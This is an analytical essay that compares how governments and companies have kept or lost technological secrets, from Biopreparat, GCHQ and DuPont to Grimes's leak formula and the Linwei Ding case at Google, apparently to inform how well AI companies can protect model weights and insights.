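The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972. Soon afterwards its leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of officially civilian institutes that secretly developed weapons from diseases such as plague and anthrax. Ken Alibek, its deputy director, later said it had employed more than 30,000 people. Outsiders were told that the institutes did ordinary medical and agricultural research, and many employees were told that the secret work was for defence.

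The secret survived a serious accident elsewhere in the Soviet weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a laboratory leak but could not prove it, and some respected Western scientists found the official story plausible.

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain while on a trip to France. Western governments had suspected a weapons programme, but the size he described shocked them. The British and American governments used his information to press Mikhail Gorbachev for access, and their inspectors visited several sites in January 1991. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and told American officials much more. As far as anyone outside government knows,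 neither Britain nor the United States used what it learned to build weapons.

Of the eight cases, Biopreparat is the best evidence that a state can hide a very large project. It stayed mostly hidden for about 16 years, and its laboratories and fermenters looked much like those of a vaccine factory. But the Soviet state also controlled the press and decided who could leave the country, and the secret came out when one of the few people who knew a great deal got permission to travel. A democratic government has much less of that control, and a company has none.

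### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis, at Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, realised that this was unnecessary. The recipient could publish one key, which anyone could use to encrypt a message, and keep secret a second key to decrypt it. Ellis proved that this was possible in principle but had no practical way to do it.

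His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *n*. Anyone can use *n* to scramble a message, but unscrambling it requires *p* and *q*, and nobody has published a quick way for an ordinary computer to work them out from *n*. A third colleague, Malcolm Williamson, devised a related method for two people to agree on a key over an open line.

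GCHQ told few people about its work on public-key cryptography and kept it classified until December 1997. The secret appears never to have leaked, but keeping it brought GCHQ little benefit. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who knew nothing of the British work, published the idea in 1976. In 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a method almost identical to the one Clifford Cocks had devised at GCHQ. It is now known as RSA, after their initials. The Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* credits Diffie and Hellman's ideas as the foundation for most security protocols regularly used on the internet.

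GCHQ eventually released six papers written between 1970 and 1987, and Diffie accepted that the British had invented public-key cryptography in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. But the public researchers had gone further. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, notes that the British did not think of digital signatures, which let a reader check who wrote a message, or see that their method solved the problem of distributing keys. He thinks these uses were obvious to people trying to protect business and private messages but not to people working for a military.

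GCHQ's secrecy limited who could work on the idea, and therefore who could notice its uses.

### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM

In 1974 an IBM team discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, while designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government later adopted for unclassified data. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the coded versions differ. In a weak cipher, some differences appear more often than they would by chance, and these reveal parts of the key.

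IBM's designers strengthened the Data Encryption Standard (DES) against differential cryptanalysis, a method of breaking ciphers. The NSA, which already knew about the method, asked them not to explain what they had done, and IBM agreed. An explanation would have taught other countries how to break ciphers and build better ones.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli researchers, rediscovered differential cryptanalysis and published it in 1990. They found that several ciphers were very weak against it but that DES held up surprisingly well. Their best attack on the full cipher needed about 140 trillion (2^47) chosen messages, far too many to be practical. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers of DES, confirmed in 1994 that the team had known about the technique all along.

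A small group inside a private company therefore helped keep the secret for about 16 years. They may have found this easier because they had little to gain by talking. IBM could profit from the technique without revealing it, since customers could buy a strong cipher without knowing why it was strong. But the designers' refusal to explain some of their choices also led outside cryptographers to suspect for years that the NSA had planted a weakness in DES.

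### Independent reinvention

Guards and laws cannot stop someone else from having the same idea. The holder of a secret has it alone only until it leaks or someone else reinvents it, whichever comes first. GCHQ kept its discovery from leaking for at least 27 years, but others reinvented Ellis's idea after six years and Cocks's method after four. Most of GCHQ's effort to keep the secret therefore came after it had lost its monopoly.

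The time needed to reinvent a secret technology varies widely. Scientists in the United States worked out in May 1940 that plutonium should be usable in a bomb. German scientists independently reached the same conclusion in July, as did British scientists early in 1941. Differential cryptanalysis took 16 years to reappear in public. Nobody matched the Canadians' TEA laser during its two years of secrecy.

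Much of the difference seems to come from how many people were thinking about the same problem and what type of knowledge was being kept secret. The discovery of nuclear fission had been public since early 1939, so every good nuclear physicist was considering the same next step, whereas few people outside intelligence agencies worked on ciphers in the 1970s. Someone can reinvent a short mathematical idea at a desk, but building a working laser or factory takes a lot of trial and error.

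An algorithmic insight in AI that can be stated in two sentences is more like Cocks's method than like a centrifuge, and thousands of well-funded researchers are looking for such insights. One of them may rediscover the secret independently long before a spy could steal it.

### Pilkington and float glass

In the early 1950s, makers of high-quality flat glass had to grind and polish both sides of every sheet. Alastair Pilkington, an engineer at the British glassmaker Pilkington but not a close relative of its owners, thought of floating a ribbon of molten glass on a bath of molten tin. Because the surface of the tin is flat, the glass would come out flat and shiny without grinding.

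American inventors had patented ideas similar to Pilkington's float glass process half a century earlier, but nobody had made them work commercially. Pilkington spent about seven years and several million pounds doing so, and its first full-size plant made unsaleable glass for more than a year. At first only a small team knew about the work, but later a factory crew had to know too. Pilkington announced the process in January 1959. There is no public count of how many people knew before then, and no well-known story of a competitor getting the method.

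Secrecy gave Pilkington time to file patents and solve the engineering problems of float glass before anyone else started. It then licensed the process, first to the American company PPG in 1962 and later to other large glassmakers, and float glass replaced ground plate glass nearly everywhere. Pilkington earned more from licensing than it could have earned by keeping everyone else out, because it could not have built glass factories all over the world quickly enough.

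In 1994 the American government sued Pilkington under antitrust law, arguing that its licences still restricted where other companies could build plants, even though the main patents had long expired and much of the know-how was no longer secret. Pilkington settled. A company could still present knowledge as a valuable secret in its contracts after competitors understood most of it.

### DuPont and titanium dioxide

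Titanium dioxide is the white pigment in paint. In the 1940s the American chemical company DuPont learned to make it with chlorine, which was cheaper and cleaner than the older sulphate process and gave a better product. DuPont opened its first chlorine plant in 1948. Everyone in the industry knew the process existed, but DuPont kept the details of its equipment and operating conditions secret.

In the early 1990s the Chinese government tried to buy the technology, but DuPont wanted $75 million for a licence. Walter Liew, an American engineer, learned around this time that Chinese officials considered the process a priority. In 1997 he met two retired DuPont engineers, Robert Maegerle and Tim Spitler, and later hired them as consultants. Both had promised on retirement not to reveal confidential information. Maegerle had worked for DuPont for 35 years and had access to details of its plant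 in Taiwan, according to the Department of Justice.

By 2004 Liew was telling the chairman of Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, that he had mastered the complete DuPont method. Pangang signed a $6.18 million contract with him in 2005 and another for $17.8 million in 2009. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Liew* (2017), recounts that Pangang's outside consultants concluded in 2009 that the technology came from DuPont and recommended getting legal advice "to avoid any possible delays".

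DuPont learned in 2009 that Liew's company might be using DuPont's information, and an anonymous letter in 2010 accused him of selling DuPont technology to China. DuPont sued him in 2011, and the FBI searched his home and offices. A jury convicted him of economic espionage in 2014, and he received 15 years in prison. The appeal judges rejected his main objections to the trade secret convictions but reversed those for obstructing justice and witness tampering, and ordered a new sentencing. Prosecutors also spent more than a decade pursuing Pangang itself. On 13 July 2026, a week into its trial, they permanently dropped the charges without explaining why, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case—With Prejudice*.

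DuPont had kept its know-how secret for roughly half a century. Liew's contracts with Pangang were worth about $28 million, far less than DuPont's asking price, so the theft may have looked like a bargain. But Liew had written in his notes from conversations with Spitler that even with "stolen prints", a plant would fail without experienced people to start and maintain it. The appeal judges described DuPont as still the largest producer, with the most competitive chlorine process. Much of DuPont's protection came from tacit knowledge, which two retired engineers could pass on only in part.

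### Centrifuges and hacking tools

In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job at an engineering firm in Amsterdam. The firm was a subcontractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German venture that enriches uranium in centrifuges. The three governments classified the centrifuge designs because the same machines can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for bombs. In 1974 Khan spent about two weeks at Urenco's Dutch plant helping to translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge. His employer had let him see far more than his original job required.

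A colleague saw centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and reported him. The firm moved Khan to less sensitive work in 1975, but he left for Pakistan at the end of that year with designs and a list of suppliers. The list may have been as useful as the designs, since Pakistan could order parts from companies that already knew how to make them. Khan's motive was Pakistani nationalism, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*.

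Pakistan was enriching small amounts of uranium by 1978 and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Iranian centrifuges ruined by sweat from people's hands were derived from the ones he had studied in the Netherlands.

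Contractors still lose secrets to insiders. Peter Williams was an executive at L3Harris Trenchant, which makes hacking tools for the United States and its allies. He stole eight components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, was sentenced to 87 months in prison in February 2026, and must pay his former employers $10 million. Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay* reports that he oversaw the company's investigation into the leak and kept stealing during it.

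The NSA lost similar tools more publicly. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing software the agency used to break into computers. Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got the files. Prosecutors convicted two NSA workers, one a contractor, who had taken large amounts of secret material home, but charged neither with supplying the group.

The most damaging tool, EternalBlue, used a flaw in Windows to take control of a computer over a network. The NSA had reportedly used it for about five years. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tool, but many computer owners had not installed it. On 12 May, the WannaCry worm used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, an attack they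 attributed to the Russian military used the same tool and caused about $10 billion in damage, according to the White House.

The NSA may also have revealed some of its methods by using them. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group widely believed to be Chinese had used versions of NSA tools several months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have copied them after seeing an NSA attack. Using a cyber weapon exposes it to copying, much as selling access to an AI model exposes the model.

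### The eight cases compared

| Secret and holder | How many knew | How long it held | Who obtained it, and how | What they gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb (United States) | About 125,000 workers at the peak, few of whom knew the whole | From the American public, until August 1945; from the Soviets, until early 1942 for its existence and 1944–45 for the design | Soviet Union, through spies inside the project | Probably one to three years, and confidence in the design |
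| Public-key cryptography (GCHQ) | A small group; no public count | 27 years, but only four to six before reinvention | Academic researchers, by reinvention | The foundation of internet security |
| Biopreparat (Soviet Union) | More than 30,000 staff, many of whom believed a cover story | About 16 years | Britain and the United States, through defectors | Knowledge of the programme and a way to press for inspections |
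| Hacking tools (NSA) | Unknown | Reportedly about five years for EternalBlue | The Shadow Brokers, by an unknown route | Other states used the published tool within weeks |
| Float glass (Pilkington) | A small team, then a factory crew; no public count | About seven years | Competitors, by buying licences | The ability to make float glass, in return for fees |
| Titanium dioxide process (DuPont) | Engineers at several plants; no public count | About 50 years | A consultant working for a Chinese state company, through retired engineers | Plant designs, but apparently not DuPont's efficiency |
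| Differential cryptanalysis (IBM and the NSA) | A small IBM team and part of the NSA | About 16 years | Academic researchers, by reinvention | A public method for testing and breaking ciphers |
| Centrifuge designs (Urenco's partners) | Staff in three countries; no public count | A few years | Khan, through his job at a subcontractor | Enriched uranium within about three years of his departure |

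### What the historical record leaves out

Like any count of secrets, this table omits those that are still hidden, so it over-represents those that failed early. Suppose 100 secrets begin in the same year and each has a 4 percent chance of coming out in any later year, so that they last 25 years on average. After 20 years, about 55 of them will have come out, after an average of only about nine years. A historian who counted only those would greatly underestimate how long secrets last.

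It is hard to say whether the historical record makes governments or companies look better at keeping secrets than they are. Governments open some of their archives after a few decades, which is how the world learned of GCHQ's success. Companies have no such duty, and if a firm used a secret process for 40 years and then closed the factory, the drawings were probably thrown away. Elizabeth's story about the ball bearings reached the forum only because she happened to know the family. Successful company secrets may therefore be missing from the record more often than successful state secrets. But governments still classify some of their best successes, and nobody can count those either.

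Known failures are also a biased sample. DuPont went to court, so much of the evidence about its loss is public. Other companies keep quiet about thefts to avoid alarming investors or customers, and some never notice them. Writers on state failures often return to the atomic spies, partly because the story is dramatic. The Manhattan Project is now also a model for proposed AI programmes. Gibbons (2026) criticises this comparison in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*.

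The adversaries also differed in strength. Soviet intelligence devoted large resources to the bomb and could recruit from communist groups in the West. There is no evidence that any intelligence service made a comparable effort to learn how Pilkington made glass. DuPont's main known adversary was a consultant who worked with two retired engineers and carelessly kept notes. DuPont might have kept its white pigment process secret for much less than half a century if Soviet intelligence had pursued it as hard as it pursued the bomb.

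Ord suggests that if the United States could not keep the design of the atomic bomb secret in wartime, keeping such secrets in peacetime or in a company might be much harder. He also gives the main objection, which is that only the Soviets spied so well, and they had unusual advantages. That seems a good reason not to treat their success as normal, but a technology that promises great power is also likely to attract unusually determined spies.

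For all these reasons, the eight cases cannot yield a success rate for either side. They are more useful for showing how secrets end.

### Patterns that survive

Insiders passed on four of the eight secrets. Fuchs, Pasechnik, Maegerle and Khan were all allowed to know much of what they passed on, and guards would not have stopped any of them. Researchers elsewhere reinvented two more, Pilkington sold its secret, and nobody knows for certain how the NSA lost its tools. The four insiders worked for two governments, a company and a state subcontractor, so both governments and firms are vulnerable to insiders.

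States seem able to hide the existence of very large projects from the public. The United States hid the Manhattan Project, which had more than 100,000 workers, for about three years, and the Soviet Union hid work involving tens of thousands for much longer. No company in the table hid anything close to that size. But the advantage depends on whom the secret is kept from. The Soviet Union learned that the Manhattan Project existed about three years before it obtained the bomb design. The claim that states hide a project's existence better than its know-how therefore holds for the American public in 1944, but not for the adversary that mattered most in the following years.

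The cases don't show that states protect know-how better than companies. DuPont kept its process far longer than Los Alamos kept the implosion design, though DuPont faced a weaker adversary. When companies held secrets for states, the results varied. IBM's small team kept a secret for the NSA for 16 years, while a Dutch subcontractor let Khan read classified documents he didn't need for his job. The subcontractor, like the contractors that employed Snowden and Williams, had taken on a state's secret without enough control over its staff.

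How quickly thieves could use a secret depended more on what they stole than on who had been guarding it. The Soviets needed about four years to turn the bomb design into a test, and Khan's colleagues needed two or three to enrich their first uranium. EternalBlue was finished software, and attackers used it within four weeks. Stolen model weights would be more like EternalBlue than like a bomb design.

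## Surveys, statistical studies and a model of leaks

Eight famous cases cannot show how often secrets leak. Surveys and archives cover far more secrets, including many that never caused a scandal. Most of this research is about companies, probably because intelligence agencies, unlike companies, generally won't answer economists' questionnaires.

### How soon rivals find out

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published what he described as the first systematic study of how fast industrial technology leaks to competitors, using data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process. They generally knew in detail how a new one worked within about a year. If development takes three years, competitors will usually have heard about the project by the halfway point, early enough to start work on their own version.

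A firm can only estimate what its competitors know. If it never noticed a leak, it will think the secret lasted longer than it did. Averages are also a poor guide to how long a firm can keep its most valuable secret. DuPont protected the details of its pigment process for about fifty years, and a company with one secret like that may have dozens of others that competitors learn within a year.

A firm can know how a product works without being able to make and sell one. Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, describes an earlier study in which he and his colleagues compared the cost and time of legally imitating 48 new products with the cost and time of developing the originals. The products came from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the American Northeast. Competitors had already imitated 34 of them. For the other 14, the researchers relied on estimates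 from the firm that had developed the product.

On average, imitation cost about 65 percent as much as the original development and took about 70 percent as long. But for about half of the products, it cost either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent as much. For about one in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original development, often because the original firm had know-how from years of making related products. Patents did not disclose this know-how, and competitors could not easily get it any other way.

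The Soviet atomic bomb would score slightly above 100 percent for time, meaning it took slightly longer to build than the American one, even though its builders had stolen American plans. A leak usually shortens the holder's lead without ending it, so Mansfield's finding that details leak within a year is less alarming for companies than it sounds.

### Secrecy compared with patents

A firm that doesn't trust secrecy can apply for a patent, which requires it to publish the invention in return for a temporary right to stop others from using it. Patents protected the firms in Mansfield's sample less than many people assume. Competitors had imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years. The firms estimated that patents had raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11 percent overall and about 30 percent for prescription drugs, because a competitor can often work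 out cheaply what is in a pill. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation quicker and cheaper by revealing information that the firm was keeping secret.

In the 1994 Carnegie Mellon survey, Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh put similar questions to a much larger group of 1,478 industrial research laboratories in the United States. They published the results in 2000. Managers estimated the share of their recent innovations for which each method had effectively protected the firm's competitive advantage. The averages for three of the methods were as follows.

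| Method | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Getting to market first | 53% | 38% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |

Secrecy did better than patents for both products and processes. This can be consistent with Mansfield's finding that rivals know the details within about a year, because Cohen and his colleagues asked whether the firm had protected its advantage, not whether the secret had held. A year may be long enough to win customers and start on the next version. Their percentages also mix how often laboratories used a method with how well it worked, so a laboratory that never applied for patents would give them a low score.

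A later survey by the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research, found a similar pattern across a much broader range of businesses. In the 2008 data, more businesses rated trade secrets as important than rated patents as important. *The Choice between Formal and Informal Intellectual Property* (Hall, Helmers and colleagues, 2014) reviews the economics of choosing between patents and secrecy, focusing on what a firm gives up by disclosing an invention to patent it.

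These surveys mainly measure protection against commercial competitors. A manager who rated secrecy as effective in 1994 was probably not thinking about a foreign intelligence service, and might not have known if one had copied the firm's files.

### East German industrial espionage

The best evidence on state theft from companies comes from the records of the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry. It had informants in West German companies, and its foreign intelligence branch kept a database of what they sent. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the flow of information from 1970 to 1989 to test whether East German industries that received more of it did more to close the productivity gap with the same industries in West Germany. They measured total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

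Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. That is 13.3 percent of the ratio itself, so if East German industry was, for example, half as productive as West German industry, it would have been about 43 percent as productive without espionage. The spying narrowed the gap, but two decades of it did not bring East Germany level with the West.

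Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information. A company that lost a thousand documents may have suffered less than one that lost a single valuable one, so counting leaks is a poor way to measure damage. The gains were especially large in industries already close to the West German standard. This fits the evidence on tacit knowledge, since engineers who can nearly make something themselves are best able to use someone else's design.

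The main difficulty is that the Stasi did not choose its targets at random. If it concentrated on industries in which East Germany was also investing heavily, some of the apparent benefit of spying could have come from that investment. Statistical controls reduce this problem but can't eliminate it. Productivity is also hard to measure in an economy where officials set the prices. The database records only what the Stasi obtained, so it cannot show how many West German secrets the Stasi wanted but failed to get.

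### Wartime secrecy orders on American inventors

During the Second World War, the American patent office ordered more than 11,000 patent applications kept secret. The inventors could not disclose their inventions or receive patents on them until the government lifted the orders together at the end of the war. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied how the orders affected both the firms that received them and later inventors.

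He concluded that the policy appears to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. This is some of the best evidence that a state can make private inventors keep quiet, because officials issued the orders before anyone knew which secrets would leak. The sample is therefore not a list of famous failures, as historians' samples often are.

However, the orders also restricted commercial use of the inventions and reduced the amount of later invention that built on them. Secrecy likewise kept outsiders from building on GCHQ's work on public-key cryptography. Firms that received orders also shifted their patenting away from the affected fields, and Gross could still detect the shift in 1960, about fifteen years after the orders had ended. This shift is harder to interpret. Some firms may have abandoned a field because the government might keep their best work secret, while others may have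 carried on with the same research and stopped applying for patents on it.

Keeping an invention from the public is also easier than keeping it from a foreign government. In December 1944 the engineer Julius Rosenberg gave Soviet intelligence a complete proximity fuze, a radio device that detonates a shell when it gets near its target. The American public learned nothing from this, so a study of public disclosure would not detect it. The war also made secrecy unusually easy. Most inventors wanted their country to win, the press cooperated with censors, and the orders had to last only a few years.

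### Counting American spies

Government secrets also leak through employees, and American security researchers have tried to list everyone known to have leaked them. Herbig (2008), in *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, studied 173 people who spied between 1947 and 2007, using a database that a Defense Department research centre had compiled largely from public sources.

That is slightly under three known spies a year. If about four million people had always held clearances, as in the late 2010s, the rate would have been about 0.7 known spies per million cleared people per year. The number of cleared people varied, but even if it had averaged only two million, the rate would have been about 1.4 per million.

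This rate is a poor guide to the safety of any particular secret. It omits spies who haven't been caught and includes some people who had no clearance of their own. It also doesn't reflect how much damage each person did. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001, counts the same as someone caught trying to sell a single document.

More importantly, the average covers millions of people whose secrets no foreign government would pay for. The Manhattan Project had three well-known spies at Los Alamos alone. Measured against the whole project's peak workforce, usually given as 125,000 to 129,000 people, over three years, that is about 8 spies per million people per year. This is more than ten times the average based on four million people, and the rate among the few thousand people who worked at Los Alamos was far higher. The risk that an insider will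 spy seems to depend heavily on how much a rival wants the secret, so the average probably understates the risk for a government's most valuable project.

Calculating a similar rate for companies would require a count of corporate spies and an estimate of how many employees have access to valuable secrets. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) studies cases in the United States from 1990 to 2019 and treats espionage as a threat to both national security and private property. Comparing the number of government and company victims in a list of such cases would still be misleading, because companies often keep quiet about thefts, while an agency that catches a spy is much more likely to involve the FBI. A fair comparison would also require knowing how many secrets each side had to lose.

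### Grimes's formula

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, the physicist Grimes (2016) tried to calculate how long a group of people can keep a secret. He wanted to show that conspiracies on the scale of a faked moon landing would soon come out. His formula contains nothing specific to conspiracies, so it could in principle be applied to secret weapons or AI projects as well.

Suppose *N* people know a secret for *t* years, and each has a probability *p* of exposing it in any given year. The probability that one person says nothing for a year is 1 − *p*. If people act independently, the probability that all of them say nothing is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the probability that at least one of them talks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes treats this as the average number of fatal leaks per year. He then applies the Poisson distribution, a standard way to describe rare and independent events,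 which gives:

Probability of exposure = 1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*))

Here exp(*x*) means *e* to the power of *x*, where *e* is about 2.718.

The difficult part is finding *p*, which Grimes estimated from three American scandals. One was PRISM, the NSA's programme for collecting internet users' data, which Snowden exposed after about six years. Grimes used the NSA's entire staff of about 30,000 as *N*, and assumed that the probability of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by the time of Snowden's leak. Putting 0.5, 30,000 and 6 into the formula gives a *p* of 4.09 in a million.

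His second case was the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated even after penicillin became available. He assumed 6,700 people and 25 years, which gives 4.2 in a million. The third was unreliable forensic work at the FBI, where his figures of 500 people and six years give about 245 in a million. Grimes used the lowest of the three values to be generous to the conspirators.

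We round *p* to 4 in a million to compare a small project with a very large one. If 2,000 people know a secret, the probability that at least one exposes it in a given year is about 0.8 percent, and the formula gives 2.4 percent over three years. For 129,000 people, the higher figure for the Manhattan Project's peak workforce, the probabilities are about 40 percent and 70 percent respectively. The table also shows the results for the FBI's value of *p*.

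| People who know | Exposed within three years, if *p* is 4 in a million | Exposed within three years, if *p* is 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 2,000 | 2.4% | 69% |
| 129,000 | 70% | 95% |

A project with 2,000 people looks very secure in one column but will probably leak in the other, and three scandals are far too few to establish which column to use.

### Errors in the formula

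Three days after the paper appeared, a reader pointed out that Grimes had mishandled groups whose size changes (nmrqip, 2016, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*). In some of his graphs, the probability that the secret had come out by a given date fell as conspirators died. That probability cannot fall over time, because a secret that has come out stays out.

Grimes (2016) fixed this in *Correction* by adding up the risk at each moment as the group shrinks or grows. The formula above assumes a constant *N*, so the correction does not affect it or the worked example.

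A smaller problem is that the result for large groups depends on the unit of time. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, applied the same model to claims about the pandemic but measured time in weeks. Using weeks instead of years raises the probability of exposure over three years from about 70 percent to about 79 percent for 129,000 people, but leaves it at 2.4 percent for 2,000 people. The formula caps the average number of fatal leaks at one per period, however many people know. This cap lowers the result for large groups when the period is a year, but makes almost no difference when it is a week.

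### Why the formula misleads

The choice of cases is a more serious problem than the arithmetic. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes estimated *p* only from secrets that came out. If most secrets of the same kind are still hidden, the true *p* is lower. Grimes accepted that this could bias his estimate, but thought his cautious assumptions elsewhere probably outweighed the bias.

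The largest of those assumptions is the number of people who knew the secret. Grimes acknowledged that most NSA employees would not have known about PRISM. If only 300 of the 30,000 knew, the same calculation gives a *p* of about 409 in a million, a hundred times higher. Counting the whole staff therefore makes *p* too low, but counting only exposed secrets makes it too high, and nobody knows which error is larger.

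Because Grimes divided the risk of a leak among everyone the NSA employed, his *p* makes sense only for an organisation's total staff. Applying it to just the 2,000 people who know a secret will underestimate the risk. Applying it to all 129,000 workers on the Manhattan Project is more consistent, since most of them, like most NSA employees, didn't know the secret.

The three scandals also involved conduct that an insider might feel a duty to expose, which is not a reason to leak a technical secret such as a better way to make glass. All three took place in American government bodies, so they provide no estimate of leaks from companies.

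Finally, the formula measures the wrong outcome for a technological secret. Grimes assumes that any leak exposes the secret to everyone, which is often false even for scandals. Hagen notes that Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged in 2006 that AT&T was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Newspapers reported it and Congress got involved, but little changed until Snowden produced documents seven years later.

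The theft of a technology can do great harm without becoming public, since a rival who steals a design has good reason to keep quiet. By Grimes's measure, the Manhattan Project kept its secret until Truman's announcement, although Soviet spies had already sent the bomb's design to Moscow. The 2.4 percent figure for a project of 2,000 people is at most an estimate of the chance that its secret becomes public. The chance that a determined intelligence service gets into the project could be many times higher, and it depends on things the formula leaves out, such as how hard the service tries and how well the project protects its computers.

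The formula does illustrate one real benefit of compartmentalisation. When the risk of an insider leak is small, it rises almost in proportion to the number of people who know the secret, so halving that number roughly halves the risk. Grimes thought that conspiracies stay secret mainly because few people are involved, not because those people are unusually discreet.

### What a fair comparison would need

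None of these studies directly compares governments with companies, and we can't combine their results into a comparison because they measure different things. Mansfield's figure of about a year is how long competitors take to learn how an ordinary product works. Gross studied whether wartime inventions stayed out of public view. Comparing the two would make the government look far better, but much of the difference could come from the type of secret and the people looking for it.

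A fair comparison would start with a list of government and company secrets that someone drew up before knowing which ones leaked. The two groups would need to be similar in value, age and the number of people who knew them, and to face similar adversaries. The researcher would then record when and how a rival obtained each secret and how much time that saved the rival, counting independent reinvention separately from theft.

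An estimate of how often secrets leak would have to include the secrets that are still safe. Suppose six out of ten secrets leaked after an average of 10 years, while the other four have lasted 25 years so far. Counting only the six that leaked would give a leak rate of about 10 percent a year. But all ten secrets together were kept for a combined 160 years, so six leaks is a rate of slightly under 4 percent a year.

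Companies and governments are unlikely to disclose the secrets they are still keeping, so the most practical evidence may be in the archives of former adversaries. A historian could check how many of Gross's 11,000 wartime inventions appear in Soviet intelligence files, if Russia ever opened them. The Stasi's records are more accessible. Its informants worked in both West German ministries and companies, so a researcher could compare what the Stasi obtained from each over the same twenty years. The researcher would still need to know which targets the Stasi had tried and failed to reach, which a database of successful reports doesn't include.

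## What has leaked from AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Nobody has compiled a fair list of that kind for AI companies either, but since 2023, courts, journalists and the companies themselves have described enough incidents to give a rough picture of what gets out. A jury has ruled on one incident and another awaits trial. For most of the rest, we depend on accounts from the companies, which want to look secure, and from the intruders, who want to look skilful.

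### The engineer who copied Google's files

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied confidential files from its network to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the files described the systems Google uses to train AI models, including its own specialised chips, the cards that carry data between them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights.

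It is unclear how much he took. Prosecutors first cited more than 500 files, then more than 2,000 pages at the trial. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) gives about 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets. These figures probably refer to different things. As the Stasi's records showed, the number of stolen pages is a poor guide to the damage.

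Within weeks of the first upload, a Chinese technology startup offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China. In a document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the company wrote that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

Google noticed the copying in December 2023, about a year and a half after it began. Ding told an internal investigator that he had uploaded files as evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave. He then booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google learned only after his resignation that he had pitched his company to investors in China, according to court papers described in ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. The FBI arrested him in March 2024, before he could settle in China.

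In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI, and an FBI official said that Ding had stolen "on behalf of China's government". In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions but upheld the seven trade-secret convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

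Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. Judge Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended this when he copied the files. Ding's application to a Chinese government talent programme, for example, dated from late 2023, months after the copying for which the jury convicted him. In the same ruling the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Google still took a year and a half to notice it.

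On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The judge thought the usual range for Ding's offences, zero to six months, was too light for what he now called a "systematic, brazen effort" to steal from Google. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* adds that Ding must pay more than $189,000. He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

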